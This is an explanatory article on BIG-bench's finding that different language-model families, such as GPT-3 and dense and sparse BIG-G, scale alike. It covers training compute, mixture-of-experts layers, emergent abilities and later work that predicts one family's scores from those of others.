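# BIG-bench's finding that different language model families scale alike on the same tasks

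## June 2022: what BIG-bench compared and what it found

In June 2022 the BIG-bench collaboration, a group of several hundred researchers, reported that two families of language models, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's BIG-G models, performed similarly on the same tasks as they grew larger. Google built BIG-G in two versions, and the version that runs only part of its neural network on each piece of text had some advantage over the version that runs all of it.

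If two companies' models have similar abilities at similar sizes despite different data and designs, an outsider can infer a good deal about an untested model from its size alone. How much depends on what the BIG-bench collaboration compared and how closely the two sets of models matched.

This account of BIG-bench relies on works that describe it, not on the collaboration's own paper, *Beyond the Imitation Game* by Srivastava and colleagues. Norelli (2024), who contributed one of the tasks, states the finding most plainly. His doctoral thesis, *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, describes the models' performance as "surprisingly consistent across different architectures" and adds that sparse models, which run only part of the network, showed some advantages.

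### The benchmark

BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, has 204 tasks and 450 authors from 132 institutions by Norelli's count. The tasks cover linguistics, mathematics, common-sense reasoning, science and more, and the contributors aimed for problems they believed were beyond the models of the day. Some are close to school exercises, such as adding three-digit numbers or unscrambling the letters of a word. Others are odder, such as Norelli's own, in which the model gets two rows of six symbols and must choose which of five sentences fits both. Human raters also attempted 24 of the tasks for comparison.

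*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher models, describes two ways to give a model such a test. In the generative setting, the model writes an answer. In the multiple-choice setting, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

The collaboration tested the models with few-shot prompting, without changing their parameters. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) describe this method as putting a few worked examples before the question. The model then continues the text. For *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected the results from the project's public repository, covering runs with zero, one, two, three and five examples.

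### Size, training compute and loss

Scale, the size of a training effort, has three common measures. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Tokens are the words and parts of words that make up the training text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that go into training. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the third follows roughly from the other two:

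C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more operations. For the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Wei and colleagues list 3.14 × 10²³.

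One quantity improves very regularly with scale, and researchers knew this before BIG-bench. It is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. For each token one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, write the relation, which Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, as a power law:

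l(x) = (c / x)^α

The variable x can be the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, as long as the other two do not limit the model's performance. The constants c and α come from fitting the curve to measurements. If α is 0.1, for example, increasing x tenfold lowers the loss by about a fifth. According to Wei and colleagues, such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

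The power law describes average loss over a great deal of text, so it does not directly predict how a model will do on a single task. Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-bench tasks using a Google model family that they call LaMDA. Up to about 10²² operations of training compute, the models scored close to chance on all six tasks, but their loss on the answers was already falling. A model can get better at predicting the right answer long before it starts giving that answer. Two families could therefore follow the same loss curve and still differ on a given task, so the similarity that BIG-bench reported is a finding beyond the power law itself.

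Tasks also differ in how they respond to scale. In Norelli's summary, tasks that depend on knowledge or memorization improved gradually and predictably. Tasks with several steps, or with brittle scoring that gives no credit for a near miss, improved abruptly at particular model sizes.

### The model families

A model family is a set of models that one developer builds in several sizes using the same recipe. Ye and colleagues describe the three families in the finding as follows:

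| Family | Developer and date | Parameters | Training text | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 125 million to 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | Alternating dense and sparse attention |
| BIG-G, dense | Google, June 2022 | 2 million to 137 billion | 2.8 trillion tokens (see below) | Gated-GELU units, relative attention |
| BIG-G, sparse | Google, June 2022 | 51 million to 46 billion | 2.8 trillion tokens (see below) | As dense BIG-G, with mixture-of-experts layers |

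All three are Transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A Transformer alternates between attention layers, in which each token draws on the tokens before it, and feed-forward layers, which process each token by itself. The entries under "Design" are variations on this plan. Gated-GELU is a mathematical function used in the feed-forward layers, and relative attention represents how far apart two tokens are. GPT-3's "sparse attention" means that in some layers a token draws on only part of the preceding text. GPT-3 still uses all its parameters on every token, so it counts as a dense family.

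Ye and colleagues list the 2.8 trillion tokens under "pre-train corpus", which may mean the text Google had gathered rather than the amount the models were trained on. The figure therefore can't be used to calculate training compute.

The same table lists dense BIG-G twice, as "T=0" and "T=1", which are sampling temperatures. In plots of BIG-bench results, Wei and colleagues use T=0 for greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most probable token, and T=1 for random sampling, where it draws a token according to the probabilities. The two entries share one row of sizes, data and design, so they are best read as one set of models that produce answers in two ways.

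Wei and colleagues list LaMDA as a dense Google family running from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, the same range as dense BIG-G. They do not say that the two are the same models, but it seems likely. Whether they are matters below, because Wei and colleagues give token counts for LaMDA at every size.

### How a sparse model works

*OpenMoE* (2024), a paper on open mixture-of-experts models, confirms that the Sparse BIG-G family is of the same type. Within a layer of a dense Transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such networks, called experts, each with its own parameters, and a small router decides which of them process each token.

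Fedus and colleagues give the usual procedure. The token arrives as a list of numbers, x. The router multiplies it by a table of trainable weights, W, and gets one score for each expert, h(x) = W · x. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

p_i(x) = e^(h_i(x)) / Σ_j e^(h_j(x))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the experts. The router then picks the k experts with the largest weights, and only these do any work. The output of the layer is the sum of their results, each multiplied by its weight:

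y = Σ p_i(x) · E_i(x), over the k chosen experts

Here E_i(x) is expert i's output for the token. Because the weights multiply this output, training can adjust the router along with the rest of the model.

Suppose a layer has eight experts of 100 million parameters each, and k is 2. If the router gives expert 3 a weight of 0.5, expert 7 a weight of 0.3, and the other six a total of 0.2, only experts 3 and 7 run. The output is 0.5 times expert 3's result plus 0.3 times expert 7's result. This token uses 200 million of the layer's 800 million parameters, and the next token may go to a different pair.

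Other things being equal, the saving in computation is smaller in a whole model than in the toy layer, because the attention layers have no experts and developers most often put experts in only every other feed-forward layer. The saving can still be large. The model in *ST-MoE* (2022) has 269 billion parameters but needs about as much computation as a dense model with 32 billion. However, all the experts take up memory whether they run or not, and they usually sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them. Developers also have to keep the router from sending most of the tokens to a few experts.

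It is unclear whether a comparison by size should count the *ST-MoE* model as 269 billion parameters or as 32 billion. The BIG-bench plots that Norelli reproduces have an "effective" parameter count on the horizontal axis. The features that Ye and colleagues use include a "FLOP-matched" count, presumably the size of the dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic. That count would exclude a sparse model's idle parameters.

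### How much sparsity gained

Fedus and colleagues report two results from BIG-bench on this point. The first is a "2×" improvement of sparse models over dense models with matched compute, on the 161 tasks that contributors supplied in JSON, a plain data format, rather than as programs. They do not say what doubled, so it would be wrong to assume that the score did. They more likely mean a saving in compute, since they state the second result in those terms.

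The second result concerns calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. The collaboration measured it on the multiple-choice tasks by the expected calibration error. This calculation groups answers into bins by the probability the model gave them, takes the absolute difference in each bin between the average probability and the share of correct answers, and averages these differences, usually giving fuller bins more weight. If a model answers 100 questions with a probability of about 0.8 and gets 60 right, that bin has an error of about 0.2. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. Calibration improved with scale in both dense and sparse models, and the sparse models were as well calibrated as a dense model that used ten times as many operations.

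Fedus and Zoph, who wrote the review with one other person, were also BIG-bench authors, as was Norelli. Their accounts show what the collaboration believed it had found, but are not independent checks of those findings.

Other work from the period makes some gain from sparsity plausible. Fedus and colleagues cite GLaM, a sparse Google family that outperformed the largest GPT-3 model with zero or one example in the prompt while using 49% fewer operations per token. But they also cite a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters that learned to predict text about four times as efficiently as dense models, yet did poorly on reasoning-heavy tasks after further training on them. Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that the benefit of sparsity shrinks as models grow. When extrapolated, their curves show it disappearing at a size equivalent to about 900 billion parameters, though all their models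 were trained on only 130 billion tokens, and more data might change the result. The BIG-bench figures therefore hold for models of the sizes that Google built for the study, and may not hold beyond them.

### What the comparison can show

The comparison between dense and sparse BIG-G is the cleaner of the two, and about as close to a controlled experiment as work with large models usually gets. One company built both, and in Ye and colleagues' table they share the training corpus, hardware and basic design. They differ mainly in the mixture-of-experts layers, so a difference in performance at equal compute is probably due to sparsity.

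GPT-3 and BIG-G differ in many respects at once. Two companies trained them two years apart, on different text and with different variants of the Transformer, and almost certainly split the text into tokens differently too. If the two families perform alike, these differences had little combined effect, but each could still matter on its own. Better data on one side may have made up for a worse design on the other, and the comparison could not show this. Measuring each influence separately requires experiments that change one at a time, above all the training data.

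Ye and colleagues give one head-to-head result over the whole benchmark, which helps show how similar the model families are. It compares a BIG-G model with 2 billion parameters, sampled at temperature 1, with GPT-3 Large, which has 760 million. The two tied in 55.3% of the comparisons, GPT-3 Large won 30.4%, and BIG-G won 14.3%. The smaller model did better, perhaps in part because random sampling hurts a model that has to write out an exact answer.

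Training data may also explain some of this. If LaMDA is indeed dense BIG-G, the 2-billion-parameter model was trained on 137 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3 Large. By the 6ND formula, training took 1.7 × 10²¹ operations for the Google model and 1.4 × 10²¹ for OpenAI's. The two models used fairly similar amounts of training compute despite very different parameter counts, but a plot against parameter count, effective or otherwise, doesn't show this similarity.

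The gap can be wider on single tasks. Wei and colleagues show that GPT-3 and LaMDA both stay near zero on a set of arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improve sharply. GPT-3 makes the jump at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations, LaMDA at 68 billion and about 10²³. The curves have the same shape, but LaMDA's rise comes at about five times the scale. Differences in training data can't be ruled out as a cause here either. Extra compute doesn't explain GPT-3's earlier jump, because the next smaller LaMDA model, with 29 billion parameters, took as much compute to train as the GPT-3 model that made the jump and still failed.

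Part of the similarity is also weak evidence that the families scale alike, because it comes from tasks that all of them failed. On Norelli's symbol task, every family stayed near the 20% expected from guessing at every size, while human raters averaged 36% and the best of them scored 100%. Two families that both guess will have nearly identical scaling curves (plots of performance against scale). When Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, they found about 45 on which no model beat chance, and about 40 more on which none did until PaLM, a later and larger Google family. So on roughly two fifths of the benchmark, GPT-3 and LaMDA were alike mainly because neither could do the tasks. The several dozen tasks on which both families improved with scale are better evidence.

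Finally, the range of models was narrow. All were Transformers trained to predict text, and only two companies had built them. The result doesn't show how models with a different architecture or training objective would scale, and two training recipes are a small sample even among Transformers. PaLM fits the pattern less well, since it beat chance on some tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not.

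## 2022 to 2023: tests on the same tasks with more model families

The original comparison involved only two developers, so researchers also examined results for DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM on the same tasks. They asked whether different families gain an ability at the same scale, and whether the scores of some families predict those of another.

### Where each family begins to succeed

Wei and colleagues studied abilities that appear abruptly as models get larger. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' performance would not predict it. Performance stays near chance and then rises steeply with scale, and model families can be compared by the scale at which the rise begins.

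LaMDA's performance on arithmetic rises at about five times the training compute at which GPT-3's does, but this is a rough estimate because developers train only a few model sizes. The next smaller GPT-3 model, trained with 1.2 × 10²² operations, failed at arithmetic, so GPT-3's threshold lies between that and 2.3 × 10²². LaMDA's lies between 2.3 × 10²² and 1.2 × 10²³. LaMDA's threshold could therefore be anywhere from about the same as GPT-3's to ten times as high.

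Part of the gap may come from how Google allocated its compute. It trained the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA, which failed, on 132 billion tokens, less than half as many as OpenAI used for the GPT-3 model that succeeded.

Chance may also affect the shape of a family's curve, because each point usually comes from a single training run. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), runs with different random seeds fall into two clusters on some tasks, and smoother scoring methods remove some but not all of the jumps.

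These thresholds are relevant to the BIG-bench finding only if LaMDA is dense BIG-G, as the matching sizes suggest. Google's announcement of the model, *LaMDA* (2022), makes this very likely. It mentions that researchers used the pre-trained LaMDA in the BIG-bench workshop, and it gives the size of the training dataset as 2.81 trillion tokens, close to the 2.8 trillion that Ye and colleagues list for BIG-G. That figure must be the amount of text Google collected, not the amount used in training, since no LaMDA model in Wei and colleagues' list trained on more than 674 billion tokens.

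On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, models from GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla (a later DeepMind family with fewer parameters and more training tokens) all guess at around 10²² operations or below. The largest model of each family, at 3 to 6 × 10²³, clearly beats chance. These results are consistent with closer agreement between the families but don't establish it. DeepMind's families have no model between these two levels, so their thresholds could differ from GPT-3's by a factor of ten. Scores above the threshold also vary widely. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists 43.9% for GPT-3, 60.0% for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla.

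### PaLM 62B against larger models

The strongest evidence against predicting ability from scale alone is a set of 14 BIG-bench tasks. On these, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beats chance, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models do not. The tasks include logic grid puzzles, reading comprehension questions from the GRE, two tests of metaphor and a set of questions in Persian. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives the training compute of the three models:

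| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 12.6 |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| LaMDA 137B | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 4.9 |

PaLM 62B has the fewest parameters of the three models, and training it took slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Nobody would have predicted from either measure of scale that it would do best. It trained on the most text, but LaMDA came fairly close with 674 billion tokens and still failed.

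Wei and colleagues suggest that possible causes include PaLM's better training data, which has more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and differences in architecture, such as splitting numbers into single digits. They add that nobody has isolated the cause, because training a model for each difference between PaLM and its predecessors would cost too much.

The 14 tasks are a third of the 42 on which Wei and colleagues found that only PaLM models beat chance. On the other 28, apparently only the 540-billion-parameter PaLM did so. That model took eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3, so scale alone may explain those results. The counts also depend on two authors' judgment of which results were near chance.

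A failure at one size can also be misleading, because a larger model of similar design may succeed. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. The largest PaLM model later beat chance without the major redesign they had proposed.

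### Changing the objective or the architecture

A company can run a cleaner test by altering one of its own models and comparing it with the original. Tay and colleagues took PaLM, which had been trained to predict each next token, and trained it a little longer on the same data with a new objective. In half of the examples, the model continued a text cut at a random point, and in the other half it filled in stretches that had been removed. When processing each token in the input, the model could also use the tokens that came after it. For the 540-billion-parameter model, the extra training took 1.3 billion tokens and 0.16% more compute.

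The resulting model, U-PaLM, beat PaLM on 19 of 21 hard BIG-bench tasks. On snarks, a test of detecting sarcasm, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 86.1%. The average over all 21 tasks rose from 64.3% to 67.7%. On two tasks, following directions and recognizing shapes from drawing commands, even the 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM did better than PaLM 540B.

Such a small increase in compute can't plausibly explain gains this large, so most of the improvement must have come from the change of objective or the change in attention that came with it. However, the researchers had chosen tasks on which PaLM improved only at its largest size or still scored near chance, which left unusual room for improvement. On the directions task, for example, PaLM 540B scored 55.3% on yes-or-no questions, hardly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The gain was smaller on four common-sense tests outside BIG-bench,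 where the average rose from 83.7% to 84.9%.

For architecture, there is a broader experiment. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, kept the training text, the tokenizer and the number of training steps the same and compared ten architectures. They trained over 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned them, which means training them further on the kind of task in the test. These are some of their accuracies on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, in percent:

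| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Transformer with gated units | 57.0 | 67.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Performer | 48.8 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | not tested |

The standard Transformer has 16 million parameters at the tiny size and 2.9 billion at XL. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search produced, does slightly better than it at the two smallest sizes but worse at the other three, so testing only small models would have led to the wrong choice for larger ones. Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute, hardly improves with size.

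The gated version is the most relevant to BIG-bench because BIG-G also uses gated-GELU units, which GPT-3 lacks. Its accuracy rises with compute almost as steeply as the standard Transformer's, with a fitted slope of 0.24 against 0.28, so the gating probably had little effect. The dip at the large size may be noise from a single training run.

The variants closest to the standard Transformer generally scaled much like it, while the more radical designs did not. GPT-3, BIG-G, Gopher and PaLM are all fairly close to the standard design, which may largely explain why their curves look alike. The evidence is indirect because the study used fine-tuned models that read the whole input in both directions, whereas BIG-bench relied on prompts alone.

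### Predicting one family's scores from the others

If families scale alike, results from some of them should help to predict the results of another. Ye and colleagues tested this on 56,143 BIG-bench records, which cover 51 models from six families on 313 subtasks. Each record gives the family, the number of parameters, the task, the number of examples in the prompt and the score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained several kinds of predictor, including a small neural network, to work out the score from the other entries. They judged the predictions on unseen records by R²:

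R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(ȳ − y)²

Here y is the actual score, ŷ the predicted score and ȳ the average of the actual scores. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0.

When Ye and colleagues withheld records at random, the neural network reached 0.95, with a typical error of 0.05. This test is easy because the training data may have included a model's results on a task with one example and with three, so the network only had to predict the result with two.

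The hardest version split the families and the tasks into three groups each, then withheld every record that combined one group of families with one group of tasks. R² fell to 0.86. The training data still included those families' results on other tasks and other families' results on those tasks. This is similar to the position of a developer who has run a new family on part of a benchmark and wants to estimate its results on the rest.

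The six families are also not fully independent, because three of them are versions of BIG-G. One consists of the sparse models, and the other two are the same dense models, counted once for each way of producing answers. If each group held two families, at least one version of BIG-G always stayed in the training data when another was withheld. Ye and colleagues think the BIG-G versions are easier to predict because Google trained them in similar ways.

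Gopher has no such close counterpart in the data, so it makes a better test. A network trained only on Gopher's records reached an R² of 0.74 on unseen Gopher results, and adding the other families' records raised this to 0.87. Results from other developers' models evidently help predict Gopher's, although this was one of the easier tests because it withheld records at random.

All these tests involve interpolation, where the sizes and tasks have been seen before and only the combinations are new. Extrapolation to larger models was much less accurate. R² was 0.70 when Ye and colleagues withheld the largest GPT-3 model and 0.15 when they withheld the largest PaLM. The typical error for PaLM was 0.27, more than the difference in score between guessing and getting half the answers right on a four-choice test.

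The two results probably differ because of the model sizes left in the training data. With the largest GPT-3 withheld, the network could still learn from Gopher at 280 billion parameters and PaLM at 540 billion. With the largest PaLM withheld, it had no results from models of comparable size. Other families' records helped where they covered the withheld model's scale.

Sudden jumps in performance fit the same pattern. A modified arithmetic task with a well-known jump was among the easiest to predict in the random test, because records from other models or prompts showed the jump. In harder tests, the network sometimes predicted jumps that did not occur.

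### How much of R² is task difficulty

The R² of 0.86 for withheld families and tasks makes the prediction look better than it is, because it pools tasks that differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose three models score 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 on an easy task and 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 on a hard one. A predictor that gives every model 0.90 on the easy task and 0.10 on the hard one gets an R² of 0.99, even though its predictions don't distinguish between the models.

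Ye and colleagues include a baseline almost this simple, which gives every task a fixed level and every model a fixed bonus or penalty on all tasks. Even this reached an R² of 0.62 in the hardest test. The researchers also calculated the correlation between predicted and actual scores within each task, where differences in difficulty between tasks can't raise the result. It averaged 0.62 for the neural network, which corresponds to a little under 40% of the variation, and 0.51 for the baseline. The families do have something in common beyond which tasks are hard for them, but much less than the pooled figure suggests.

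*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), part of a forum dispute over a similar point, tested whether tasks that improved a lot from one model size to the next also improved a lot at the following step, and found that they did not. For PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters accounted for only 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion.

Some commenters blamed noise, since tasks often have few questions and small models mostly guess. The author answered that pure noise would make the correlation negative, because a lucky score for the middle model inflates the first gain and shrinks the second. Others pointed out that if performance on each task follows an S-shaped curve, a task that has just improved sharply may have little room left to improve, while one still at chance level may be about to improve sharply.

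The dispute is compatible with Ye and colleagues' high R². Subtracting one score from another removes the task's basic difficulty, which is easy to predict. This leaves the timing of improvement, which is hard to infer from two or three widely spaced models.

### Ties between models that mostly guess

Near-chance scores also make direct comparisons between families harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues compared GPT-3 Large with the 2-billion-parameter BIG-G model, and 55.3% of the comparisons were ties. These ties could mean that the two families have about the same abilities at that scale, or that neither model could do the tasks.

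The task lists by Wei and colleagues support the second explanation. They include 87 tasks on which GPT-3 and LaMDA never beat chance and 25 on which one of these families beat chance only at large sizes. Models as small as the two in the comparison should score near chance on all 112, which make up 53% of the benchmark. The share of ties is very close to 53%. The match may be partly a coincidence, because Ye and colleagues counted subtasks and left out those on which every model scored zero. Some ties must also come from tasks that both models did equally well, but shared failure could easily account for most of them.

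When ties are excluded, the families look less alike. GPT-3 Large did better on about two-thirds of the remaining tasks, even though the two models were trained with similar compute. Greedy decoding might have narrowed the gap.

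## 2024 to 2025: why different families fall on shared curves

By 2023, researchers had found that model families often gained the same abilities along curves of similar shape, but that some families needed several times as much training compute as others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed an explanation for both findings in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They suggested that language models share a few underlying capabilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into these capabilities.

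### From benchmark scores to shared capabilities

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models, which have had no later training to follow instructions, from 21 families. The scores came from eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The researchers then looked for a few numbers per model from which they could approximately reconstruct all its scores:

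B_i,m ≈ γ_i · S_m

B_i,m is the score of model m on benchmark i, and S_m is a short list of the model's capability measures. γ_i lists the weight of each capability in that benchmark. The dot means that each capability is multiplied by its weight and the results are added.

They derived these measures using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasized mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%.

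Part of this pattern is unsurprising because the models ranged from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and almost any two benchmarks will correlate across models that differ that much in size.

The next equation links capabilities to training compute:

S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f

C_m is the model's training compute and f is its family. θ_f is the rate at which each capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and ν_f is the family's starting level. Together they describe the family's compute efficiency. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). This fit is good evidence of a linear trend in families such as Pythia and OPT, which have eight sizes each, but little evidence in families with only two models, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

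The last equation predicts accuracy on a harder task:

Y_m ≈ h · σ(β · S_m + α), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Y_m is the accuracy of model m, β gives the weight of each capability in the task, and α reflects how easy the task is. The sigmoid σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and h is the ceiling, which was 1 in most of the fits. β, α and h do not depend on the family, so models from every family should fall on the same curve once their capabilities are known.

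### How a smaller model can win

Suppose there is only one capability, S, and two families, A and B. In family A, S = log₁₀(C) − 22, and in family B, S = log₁₀(C) − 22.7. Accuracy on some task is σ(4S − 4) for both.

| Model | Training compute | Capability S | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²³ | 1.0 | 50% |
| B, small | 10²³ | 0.3 | 6% |
| B, medium | 2 × 10²³ | 0.6 | 17% |
| B, large | 5 × 10²³ | 1.0 | 50% |

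Family B needs five times as much compute as family A to reach the same capability. The two families' curves have the same shape when plotted against compute, with B's further to the right, and they fall on a single curve when plotted against S. GPT-3 and LaMDA looked much like this on arithmetic. The medium B model also scores lower than the A model despite using twice the compute, just as GPT-3 and LaMDA scored lower than the smaller PaLM 62B on some BIG-bench tasks. If the families also had different slopes θ_f, the gap between them would widen or narrow with scale.

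Ruan and colleagues put all models on one scale by asking how much compute a reference family would need to match each of them:

log(C̄_m) = (β · S_m + α − b) / w

C̄_m is this equivalent compute. The constants w and b are the slope and intercept of the line relating β · S + α to the logarithm of compute in the reference family. The researchers used Meta's Llama-2 as the reference. In the example, with A as the reference, the large B model has an equivalent compute of 10²³.

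Real models show similar gaps. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, the Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 43.8% on MMLU, while BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters and more than four times the training compute, scored 30.9%. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the two scored almost the same, at 77.7% and 76.4%.

A family's efficiency can therefore differ between abilities. Phi-2, a small model from a family that Microsoft trained partly on synthetic text, reached 57.9% on MMLU with 2.3 × 10²² operations. Falcon-40B scored 57.0% with ten times the compute. But Falcon was well ahead on HellaSwag, by 85.3% to 74.9%, and on a multilingual test where Phi-2 did little better than guessing. A single number for each family could not represent these differences, so θ_f and ν_f have a value for each capability. Phi's efficiency is also somewhat overstated, because the compute figure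 excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

### Predicting BIG-bench tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested their method on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B and used it to predict the performance of the other 30. Many of the 47 were already close to perfect at arithmetic, so for the arithmetic tasks they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level and removed the school mathematics benchmark from the capability measures.

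The capability measures predicted the stronger models' scores accurately and much better than training compute did. The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the curves also fit models released over the next few months, including Llama 3.1 405B. With dozens of models on one plot, jumps that had seemed sudden looked like steep but smooth S-curves.

However, each of these predictions needs the stronger model's own scores on ordinary benchmarks. The method can estimate how an existing model will do on a harder task, even when its developer keeps the training compute secret. Forecasting a model that nobody has trained yet also requires knowing how efficient its family is. Leaked test questions could make a family look more efficient than it is by raising its scores.

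### Training data matters more than architecture

The values of θ_f and ν_f combine the effects of everything that sets a family apart, including its training text and architecture, so they don't explain why one family is more efficient than another. Separating the causes requires retraining models with one thing changed at a time. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) did this to study how a model's loss on ordinary text relates to its loss on test questions. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from their own models and public ones.

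On a test question, they calculated the loss on the correct answer alone. The two losses followed a shifted power law:

L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

L_text is the loss on ordinary text and L_test is the loss on the test. E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on a given dataset could reach, and K and κ come from fitting the curve. More training moves a model along its curve towards lower losses. If the researchers changed one part of the recipe and the new models stayed on the old curve, that part did not affect the relationship between text loss and test loss.

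Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Replacing Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba barely moved it, even though Mamba is a state-space model, which updates a fixed-size summary of the preceding text instead of using attention layers. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect, and changing the model size, the length of text processed at once or the optimizer settings had almost none.

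These are the average losses of models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens:

| Training text | Llama, ordinary text | Mamba, ordinary text | Llama, tests | Mamba, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.63 | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 3.61 | 4.78 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | 3.41 | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.70 |

The Llama models do equally well on ordinary text whether they are trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational content, or on C4, a more general web collection. But their test losses differ by 0.74, whereas switching between Llama and Mamba never changes the test loss by more than 0.16. Most of the 0.74 gap comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions, where the loss is 2.24 with FineWeb-Edu and 5.33 with C4. The C4 model is slightly better on two common-sense tests, so the educational text mainly helped with exam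 questions.

If the same holds for larger models, GPT-3 and BIG-G may have scaled alike partly because their training texts were similar. Such a finding would also strengthen the case that PaLM's training data helped it beat larger models.

But the models trained for the study were tiny compared with those families, and the researchers measured loss, not accuracy. Mamba never beat chance on a set of difficult science questions, yet its losses on them still followed the power law. One architecture could also need ten times as much compute as another to reach a given loss on text and still lie on the same curve. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier comparison of ten architectures, in which some used compute much more efficiently than others.

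### Why average loss is not enough

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, found a similar effect of data on accuracy. They trained two series of models with the same architecture and text sources, but mixed the sources in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. Among public models from several families, they also found that models with the same average loss could have quite different scores.

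Their explanation is that average loss counts every token equally, although only some tokens depend on the ability that a test measures. In a puzzle about people swapping balls, for example, predicting which ball someone ends up with requires keeping track of the swaps, while many of the other words are easy to guess. Ge and colleagues therefore gave each token its own weight:

L_m = −(1/N) · Σ w_i · log(p_i,m)

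L_m is the weighted loss of model m, N is the number of characters in the text, w_i is the weight of token i, and p_i,m is the probability that the model gave to that token. The Capability Salience Vector is the list of weights. The researchers alternated between fitting an S-curve from weighted loss to accuracy and adjusting the weights to reduce the errors of that curve. They fitted it on smaller models and then predicted the scores of larger ones. The square roots of their mean squared errors give the typical error, in percentage points:

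| Test | Plain loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15 | 4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 24 | 5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 8 |
| C-Eval and CMMLU (Chinese exams), each | 16 | 6 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 7 |

Because the researchers chose the weights to make the families line up, agreement among the models used for fitting is weak evidence. The predictions for larger models are better evidence, but the fitting data included smaller models from all the same families. The text used to measure the losses also included examples from the benchmarks. The method might do worse on a new family or on text unrelated to the benchmarks.

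### Sparsity helps knowledge more than reasoning

The BIG-bench collaboration estimated an overall twofold gain from sparsity across many tasks, but more recent experiments suggest the gain depends on the task.

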